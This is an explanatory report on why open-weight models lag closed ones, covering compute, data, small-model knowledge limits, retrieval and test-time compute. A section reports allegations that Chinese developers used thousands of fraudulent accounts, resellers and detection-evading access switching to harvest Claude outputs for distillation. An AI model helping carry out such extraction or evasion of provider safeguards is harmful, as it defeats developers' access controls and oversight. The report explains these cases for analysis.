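Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are collections of tasks with a reliable way to score each attempt. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, regards these as the real bottleneck. They must be varied, hard to cheat and accurately scored, and Beren thinks each developer has to build its own. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, so this is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement.

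Western companies also buy expert data from Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by hiring specialists in subjects such as medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren argues that Chinese developers could hire their own experts but find it cheaper to collect answers from a model. On that view, the closed companies have better expert data mostly because they spend more on it.

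Customers supply another kind of data, and closed companies probably have more business customers to learn from, as *How far behind are open models?* pointed out when comparing public and private tests. A comparison of two closed models gives indirect evidence that this matters. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests, but users had a better experience with Opus 4.5, which the researchers attribute partly to Anthropic's long work on its programming agent, Claude Code. Benchmarks hardly show this kind of advantage.

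Releasing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to learn from customers, because other companies can host the model. Fireworks, one such host, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. When a customer's task fails there, the model's developer normally doesn't find out.

Closed companies can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Higher pay is only weak evidence of better results, though, and DeepSeek has produced methods that researchers elsewhere admire.

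### Who chooses to publish

Part of the lag comes from business incentives rather than ability. A company with the best model can charge a lot for it, while a company that is behind may gain more by giving its model away. Ball argues that Chinese developers publish partly because they know few people would pay for a second-best model from China.

The lag also depends on which models companies choose to publish, and those choices can change. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company kept Muse Spark closed when it launched in April 2026. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. If a company published a frontier model, the lag would disappear immediately, with no change in anyone's compute.

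### Why catching up costs less than leading

OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could be trained to reason at length, so competitors knew where to focus. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as much, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the later stages of training added little compute. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of o1's announcement.

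Biology provides a better-documented case. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was far ahead of its rivals. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 for AlphaFold 2.

Copying still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag doesn't contradict this, because Moonshot only trained the existing K3 further.

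Published methods and job moves spread knowledge too. DeepSeek has published its main training methods, which closed companies read, and researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer companies. Epoch AI concludes that copying doesn't favour poorer companies by much. That seems too pessimistic about the lag in months, because a developer six months behind can learn from everything the leaders have revealed in that time, while the leaders learn only from the occasional method they don't already have.

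Open-weight developers also make their own improvements. Moonshot says that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute as K2's. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told 李 that a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, makes 20 trillion tokens of training text as useful as 40 trillion. Closed companies also make improvements but publish few of them, so the net gain on the frontier is unknown.

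### The distillation allegations

In a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had found new, disguised methods of getting around its defences. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reports that OpenAI blamed DeepSeek employees in the memo.

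According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through internet addresses, account details that matched staff members' public profiles and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders cannot inspect these records.

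In the table, the token column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has suggested as a typical length.

| Developer | Exchanges, per Anthropic | Approximate tokens | Main targets, per Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | tool use, coding, control of a computer, images |
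| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding by agents, tool use |

For comparison, the R1 samples DeepSeek used to train smaller models came to about 4 billion tokens, so the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to matter. But if copying Claude were the main source of ability, MiniMax should be ahead of Moonshot, and it isn't. This comparison is rough, because the three companies may have collected text from other models or in ways Anthropic didn't detect.

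The US government took up the accusation. In April, Kratsios wrote in a memo that distilled products can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A State Department cable that month said that distilled products do not reproduce the original's full performance. If so, distillation shortens the measured lag more than the real one.

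On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he said Moonshot had built an internal system that switched quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard. The day before, Huang had responded to rumours by denying that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models, and had credited its design. His denial doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some of Claude's answers in training. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claims, and some pointed to K3's technical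 innovations. Ball, whose employer competes with Moonshot, also wrote that distillation can't explain K3's performance.

Fable 5's answers could have affected only the last stage of K3's training. Anthropic released Fable about five weeks before K3, when K3's pre-training was almost certainly over, and the US government forced Fable's withdrawal for security reasons about a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could, however, have collected text from older Claude models much earlier.

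### Reading K3's results as evidence

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. Training on Claude's outputs would explain this, but the web also contains many conversations with Claude, which any developer may have collected by accident.

The other supposed sign is K3's weakness at hacking, which The Decoder linked to Anthropic's filters. Anthropic also restricts biology, yet thezvi reports that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, while Fable refused most of the questions. If K3's weak areas simply matched Fable's refusals, K3 should have done badly on that test. K3 could still have learned the material from older models.

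The hacking results may have other explanations. One tester whom thezvi quotes found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests and suspected that it was poor at complex reasoning. Another said he had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model. In Import AI, Clark describes K3 as somewhat brittle and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to benchmarks. Either weak reasoning or benchmark tuning could produce these results without distillation, so they do little to settle the dispute.

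### The lag without distillation

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, an open-weight model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. Another clue is that OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy, and these gains in tokens and parameters don't convert directly into compute savings.

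Beren thinks the effect is much smaller, because a stronger model's text mainly gives the student a start and most of the improvement comes later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a model could learn to reason this way without any examples from another model, though less efficiently. A developer without access to a stronger model can also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts.

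Anthropic's allegations include the use of Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and the company says such campaigns can also aim to produce tens of thousands of training tasks. If that is right, closed models have been supplying part of what Beren considers the bottleneck, and losing access to them would hurt more than Beren expects.

The closest thing to an estimate of distillation's effect in months comes from K3. Greenblatt judged its pre-training to be about eight months behind, while thezvi's median guess for the whole model was six. The two-month difference includes the effect of Moonshot's own reinforcement learning as well as any effect of distillation, and both numbers are informal guesses. A preliminary calculation puts K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. This is evidence against a sudden boost from Fable, but earlier models on the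 line may also have learned from closed models.

There is no sound estimate of how long the lag would be without distillation. A proper test would mean training the same model twice, once with text from closed models and once without. Microsoft recently tried to train a model to reason without examples from other models, but Beren doubts that the company could remove all of them from its web data.

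### Weighing the causes

Epoch AI's essay examines whether any of three ways to save compute helps poorer developers much more than richer ones, since equal savings would leave the tenfold gap unchanged. Inventing better methods probably favours richer developers, who can run more experiments. Copying helps both, since each can copy the other. Distillation favours poorer developers, but probably by less than tenfold. The essay concludes that compute matters most and that poorer developers probably can't compete fully at the frontier.

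That conclusion is about matching the frontier, which is harder than staying close to it. On the assumptions used earlier, an efficiency advantage of three to five times is enough to keep the lag to six months, and Epoch AI's guess for distillation falls roughly in that range. Some of that advantage could also come from publicly known methods and from needing fewer resources to repeat a result than to reach it first, so the match doesn't show that distillation provides most of it.

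Limited compute is the best-supported cause of the lag, mainly because it restricts experiments and reinforcement learning. Training compute alone explains individual results poorly, as Qwen3 and gpt-oss show, and Ergo's longer lag suggests that skill and experience matter a lot. There is much less evidence that customer feedback and pay contribute. The best-supported reason the lag isn't longer is that repeating a known result takes fewer resources than achieving it first. Researchers matched or nearly matched both o1 and AlphaFold 2 within months. Distillation probably helps most with coding and tool use, which Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude and which are among the abilities the newest benchmarks measure.

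## What fits into a small model: skills and facts

Developers with little compute have to train smaller models, and small models are all that most people can run at home. In February 2026, a model that fits on one gaming graphics card scored about as well on Epoch AI's general index as OpenAI's o1, the best closed model of December 2024. Developers have improved the skills of models of a given size every year, but the number of facts a model stores per parameter has hardly changed. A small model can therefore match an older, larger one at mathematics or programming but recall far fewer facts.

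### How far behind a model on one graphics card is

Meta released Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. Eleven months later, Google released Gemma 2 9B, which has about an eighth as many parameters but scores higher in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, at 119.5 against 113.1. Llama 2 was already well behind the frontier when it was released, since GPT-4, which came out four months earlier, scores 126.0.

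Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a more recent small model released on February 25, 2026, came closer to the frontier. It has 35 billion total parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 144.9 and o1 scored 142.8, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the two are about level. At half a byte per parameter, Qwen 3.5 Flash takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a 32-gigabyte gaming card.

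The first closed model to score at least 144.9 was the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was 11 months behind the frontier at release. That lag is a rough figure, since it would be 14 months (compared with o1) if Qwen 3.5 Flash's true score were 3 points lower, and about 7 months (compared with GPT-5) if it were 3 points higher.

The result fits Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis, which found that models of up to 40 billion parameters running on consumer cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. In early 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were about six months behind on the same index without the allowance for noise, so being limited to one gaming card added roughly five months.

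Mozilla's September 2026 figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, show the same penalty as a gap in scores. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6, 10 points behind the leader, and the best one for a single GPU scored 40, 23 points behind. The gap would be wider for someone with a gaming card if Mozilla counted data-centre processors as single GPUs, since these can have several times the memory. Inkling-Small, Tom's Hardware's example of a model that fits on one processor, needs at least 180 gigabytes.

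### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much ability a model has for its size:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

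Nobody has a reference model of every size, so the researchers estimated the effective number of parameters from two curves. They trained small models of 5 million to 828 million parameters on different amounts of text, and fitted a curve for how the error on test answers falls as the model and its training data grow. Because models that small do little better than guessing on most benchmarks, they used larger, finished models to fit a second curve that relates error to benchmark score. They then read both curves backwards to convert any score into a number of parameters, assuming that the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

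They applied the method to 29 open models that had only been pre-trained, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they called the densing law. A version covering 51 models up to April 2025 appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, a model can match one from a year earlier with less than a tenth of the parameters.

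Epoch AI's index gives similar halving rates, although it uses different tests. Gemma 2 9B is almost three halvings smaller than Llama 2 70B, which works out to one halving every 3.8 months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, did 13 months earlier, which works out to one halving every 3.1 months. These pairs are favourable, but the law only describes the best models at each date.

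The exact rate is uncertain. The five benchmarks are public, and a Baidu base model could reproduce 96% of one of them, HumanEval, from memory. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test questions may have inflated some densities. If leaks became more common over time, the measured growth rate is too high. The effective sizes also extend far beyond the largest reference model the researchers trained, although they checked the second curve against two models with tens of billions of parameters.

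The researchers also have an interest in the result. Some work for ModelBest, and the team develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study and supplied the training text for the reference models. The agreement with Epoch AI's index suggests that this didn't distort the trend much. A more basic objection is that the law holds for skills but not for facts.

### Where the extra skill comes from

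Much of the gain comes from training small models on far more text. Xiao and colleagues estimate pre-training compute as six operations per parameter per token, and this rule can be combined with Epoch AI's compute figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 trillion | 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 4.3 × 10²³ | 8 trillion | 880 |

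Gemma's training used about half the compute but over 30 times as much text per parameter. Training small models on this much text is now normal. Epoch AI finds that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models train on about 20 times as much as a well-known 2022 rule for using compute efficiently recommends. Developers accept the inefficiency because small models cost less to run. The text is also cleaner. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion carefully filtered tokens, against 1.4 trillion for Llama 1.

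Reinforcement learning can add skill without adding parameters. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, but R1 scored 6.7 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gain equal to about half a year of progress at the frontier. Distillation can also help, especially with reasoning traces, but shrinking a model doesn't reliably make it denser, meaning more capable for its size. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from. The small Llama models that Meta and others made by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B were less dense than the original, possibly because they had too little training afterwards.

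Mixture-of-experts designs and quantization let a given machine run a larger model. Qwen 3.5 Flash needs only about as much arithmetic per token as a 3-billion-parameter model, so it can answer quickly on a home computer.

### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers it has never seen. Learning the method takes some parameters, but applying it to new numbers takes no additional ones. A model has to store unrelated facts individually, however, because knowing when one bridge opened does not help it work out when another did.

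Information theory sets a minimum on the storage a fact needs. If a town could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512 possibilities. Better training can bring a model closer to that minimum but not below it.

Models can also need less capacity to memorise facts that follow a rule. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models to memorise invented facts, each linking one entity to another. Some sets of facts were random, while others followed a rule, such as that if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling. From 360 facts upwards, models needed less capacity for the sets with rules. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the training less thoroughly, so a model doesn't automatically find every regularity it could use.

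### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models can store by training them on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, so the researchers could calculate exactly how many bits a model had to store to answer correctly. Models of many sizes and designs reached a limit of about 2 bits per parameter.

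Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using four bytes per parameter instead of two raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter in their larger experiments, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. This holds even though, with careful tuning, the main part of their model had to grow only slowly as they added facts. Every model also has a table with one row of parameters for each item in its vocabulary. They gave every entity its own row, so the table grew with the number of facts until it held 99% of the parameters. Their largest set had only 49,920 facts, so it is weak evidence by itself about models with billions of parameters.

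The table applies these capacities to two model sizes. The first row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's result for parameters rounded to half a byte, a format many people use to run models at home.

| Capacity per parameter | 30 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 bits | 21 billion bits | 700 billion bits |
| 2 bits | 60 billion bits | 2 trillion bits |
| 3.6 bits | 108 billion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |

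Suppose that storing a fact means recording one answer out of a million possible ones, which takes about 20 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model can hold at most 3 billion such facts and the larger one 100 billion. The larger model can hold 33 times as many whatever the capacity per parameter, as long as it is the same for both models.

These are upper limits, and real models also need parameters for grammar and skills. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Small models fall far short of this partly because of how they are trained. In the experiments, a model had to see a fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording, to store it at the full 2 bits per parameter. With 100 repetitions, capacity halved. When the researchers mixed in seven times as much useless text, capacity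 fell by another factor of 20. Labelling the useful text by its source cut that loss to a factor of two.

Rounding the parameters to one byte each did not reduce how much the models could store, but rounding them to half a byte cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The tested models were already full, so an ordinary model with room to spare would probably lose less, and newer rounding methods may do better. Comparing a home copy with a less compressed version is still worthwhile for anyone who relies on it for facts. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models with the same total parameters stored only 1.3 times as much.

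### Closed-book tests

A closed-book test asks factual questions that a model must answer from what it has stored. OpenAI's SimpleQA is a well-known example. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces another, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and uses it to test 201 models. The questions cover subjects such as the founding years of universities and the research fields of little-known computer scientists.

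Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. The table shows the scores that Li's fitted line implies. Li's stated uncertainty works out to about 8 points in either direction.

| Total parameters | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24% |
| 7 billion | 38% |
| 35 billion | 49% |
| 235 billion | 62% |
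| 1 trillion | 72% |

The line rises by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in parameters because people write about a few things constantly and about most things rarely. Small models learn the facts that appear most often, and larger models also learn rarer ones. On the easiest questions, ten times the parameters added only 7 points, because even small models knew most answers. It added 30 points at the fourth difficulty level but only 2 at the hardest, where even the largest models knew few of the answers.

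Among models released in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, Claude Fable 5 80.5%, GLM-5.2 72.2% and MiniMax M3 63.9%. A smaller model can be better than a larger one on skills but much worse on facts. Qwen 3.5 Flash is smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and ahead of it on Epoch AI's general index, but by Li's line, a model of its size would score about 20 points lower on factual questions than one of R1's size.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score much better than active parameters did, which agrees with the storage experiments. Kimi K3 can therefore hold far more facts than a model with fewer total parameters that does the same amount of arithmetic per token.

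Li also used the test to check the densing law. If factual knowledge followed the law, scores at a fixed model size would rise about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Even at the top of that interval, factual knowledge per parameter would double only about every 14 months, four times as long as the law predicts. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require reasoning, scores at a fixed model size rose about 2 points a month.

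The way Li chose the questions makes size look somewhat more important than it is. Li used six models, from half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, to define the levels of difficulty, and threw out the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This partly built in a correlation with size. SimpleQA has no such filter, and size still explained 90% of the variation in developers' published scores. Scores at a given size also barely changed over time. But Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten open-weight models.

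Refusals are a bigger problem for the comparison over time, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer and some newer models give that answer more often. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from Opus 4.6's 73.5%, and Li attributes the drop to caution rather than lost knowledge. If newer small models are also more cautious, their scores may hide a modest gain in knowledge, but a doubling every 3.5 months would be too large to hide this way.

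Size is also only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. For well-known places and institutions, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Few of the many texts that mention a famous bridge say when it opened. Models also knew the founding years of academic journals better than the journals' fame would suggest, and those of towns much worse. Longer reasoning sometimes helps a model recall a stored fact, but Li found no benefit on the most obscure questions.

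### Letting a small model search

Looking facts up is the obvious remedy, and it works best on exactly the questions where a small model's memory is weakest. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but did well when they could retrieve a relevant text. How much search helps depends on how often the model uses it:

score with search = k + (1 − k) × a × s

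Here k is the share of questions the model can answer from memory, a is the share of the remaining questions on which it searches, and s is the share of those searches that lead to the right answer. The formula assumes that searching never causes the model to get a question wrong that it could have answered from memory.

Li's line gives k as 48% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. If both models search on 60% of the questions they can't answer (a), and 85% of those searches succeed (s), the small model scores 75% and the large one 86%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 12. If both search on every question they can't answer, they score 92% and 96%. The values for a and s are invented, but the example shows that the decision to search matters as much as the quality of the search.

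Small models often fail to detect when they need to look something up. On Li's founding-year questions, models gave a wrong year 37% to 47% of the time, but they were wrong about capital cities less than 1% of the time. Almost any four-digit number looks like a plausible year. A small model used for facts should therefore search every time, even when its answer sounds confident.

Search results are also least reliable for obscure subjects. When Li checked draft questions against the web, between a third and almost half of the varied ones at the most obscure level failed. An academic database credited two little-known computer scientists with over 45,000 citations each because it confused them with namesakes in other fields. A small model that relied on that database would repeat the error, while a model with knowledge of the field might treat the number as suspicious.

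Reading and planning add further errors. In Caciolai and colleagues' phone test, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came within 10 points of Claude Opus 4.7 at finding information but trailed it by almost 50 on ambiguous requests. The phone's apps are much tidier than the web, so a small model would probably do worse at web search. Errors also compound. If a question needs five lookups and each has an 85% chance of success, the model answers correctly only 44% of the time.

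The hardest failure to fix occurs when a model lacks a fact and has no cue to search for it. For example, someone might ask a small model to check a contract without mentioning that an unusual local law applies. A model that has stored the law may bring it up, but one that hasn't has nothing to prompt a search. Closed-book scores probably understate this problem, because every test question already identifies the fact to find.

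People who choose a small model to work offline or keep their data private may not want it to search the web. They can store documents on their own machine instead. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, which is roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text and fits easily on a laptop's disk. With a copy of it, the model can look up most well-known facts offline, but not specialist material that Wikipedia leaves out.

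## Letting a small model spend more computation on each answer

Search can supply facts that a small model lacks. For problems that require reasoning, the model can instead use more test-time compute, which is the computation it does while answering. Its tokens are cheap, so it can write many more of them. On competition mathematics, this has brought models with 3 or 4 billion parameters close to much larger closed models released only months earlier. The gains are smaller on most other work, and a single call to a stronger model can be both cheaper and more accurate.

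### Ways to spend test-time compute

The simplest way to spend more computation on an answer is to have the model reason for longer first, but this has limits. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which one very long chain of reasoning did worse than several shorter ones with the same total budget.

A model can also attempt the problem several times and return the most common final answer. This method, called voting, requires answers that can be compared, such as numbers.

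A checker, rather than a vote, can choose among a model's attempts. The checker may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another model trained to spot errors. Sometimes the model checks its own attempts.

Search over partial solutions uses the checker before the solutions are complete. In beam search, the model might write 16 versions of the first step. The checker scores them, the search keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete, so little computation goes to solutions that start badly.

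### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is right one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one correct answer in 20 tries. But on average only two of the 20 answers will be correct, so picking one at random still gives a 10% success rate.

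Sampling many answers from a model and choosing the most common one favors whatever the model already tends to answer. On a yes-or-no question, 25 votes raise a 60% success rate to 85% but lower a 40% rate to 15%. When many answers are possible, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. But if the model is right 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, that wrong answer will win almost every vote.

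A checker can find a rare correct answer, but only if it seldom accepts wrong ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the model tries again until the checker accepts something:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one correct answer in 20 attempts | Accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 69% |
| 1% | 18% | 17% |

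More attempts cannot improve the last column, because they produce more wrong answers for the checker to accept by mistake.

Attempts also help less when a model fails the same problems every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's long tasks.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem. On 128 competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model found the correct answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. When the researchers used voting or a scoring model to pick out the correct answers, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems.

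Programming results looked better because tests could check the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system that made a single attempt solved 43%. But the successful attempts were identified using the benchmark's own grading tests. A programmer fixing a new bug rarely has a complete set of tests, so 56% is an upper limit on what the method would achieve in practice.

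More attempts did not help every model. Eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in a programming contest collection after 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger, which answered each question once. They gave the small model extra computation worth as much as the larger model's additional training and running costs. For a model M times larger, the small model's budget is

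M + 3(M − 1) / R

times the computation of a single answer. R is the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on, and the 3 appears because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as answering. With M = 14, the budget is 258 answers' worth at R = 0.16, but only 16 at R = 22.

The small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. With the tighter budget, it did better only on the easier ones. On the hardest fifth of questions, no method helped much at any budget. Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, so the fair comparison for them is 14 answers from the small model against one from the large model, which is close to the least favourable case for the small model. Snell and colleagues also left out the computation needed to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts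 per question.

More computation sometimes lowered the score. On easy questions, long beam searches found solutions that the checker scored too highly, including some padded with repetitive steps. When the model revised its own answers, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into wrong ones. Choosing among all the versions instead of always taking the last made this less common.

### Small models against much larger ones

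*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a mixed answer to the question in its title. It tested small models with several kinds of search, while the large models answered once. The tests used two sets of mathematics problems, of which AIME 2024 is the harder.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | search | 72.2% | 10.0% |
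| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | search | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The 1-billion-parameter model won narrowly on the easier set and lost clearly on the harder one. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 3-billion-parameter model solved two more of them than Llama 405B. The distilled model gained 20 points on AIME from search, but it had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

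The large models would also have improved with search. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.0% with search, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 83.8% when answering once and 91.8% with search. Some of the "small" systems also used large checkers, with up to 72 billion parameters. When the 7-billion-parameter model used a 7-billion-parameter checker instead of the largest one, its score fell from 91.0% to 88.0%.

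The strongest small models of 2026 need no separate checker. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that attempts each problem 32 times and lists five claims on which each attempt depends. It then tries to refute each claim and weights each attempt by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. An attempt with all five claims intact has a weight of 1, and one with three intact has a weight of 0.08. The final answer is the one with the highest total weight, so two attempts with all five claims intact outweigh five attempts with three intact that agree on a different answer.

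| Test | VibeThinker-3B, one answer | With 32 attempts and checking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 70.2% | 72.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |

Extra computation added only 3 to 4 points, so most of the model's strength in mathematics comes from its training. The model came out in June 2026, seven months after the two closed models, and roughly matched them on mathematics. On the science questions, which need more stored knowledge, it still scored well below the 83.3% that OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025, a lag of at least 14 months. These are Weibo's own results, and the scores for the closed models come from published reports and leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ.

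In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, which are harder to check than numerical answers. Training began with 7,500 proofs written by a 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. QED-Nano works on a problem, summarises its progress, and starts again from the problem and the summary, a cycle it also followed during reinforcement learning. With up to 2 million tokens per problem, its score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 40% to 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's. The gain is much larger than VibeThinker's, but it required training for one narrow task.

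### When extra computation works

A small model can match a large one if each step is within its ability, there is a way to recognise a good answer, and the large model doesn't get the same extra computation. Stronger models can make the steps easier by writing procedures for the small model to follow. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), such procedures raised the average score of GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model, on four benchmarks from 49% to 76% on average, and to 91% with the best procedure. The method works when parts of the task can be turned into fixed steps.

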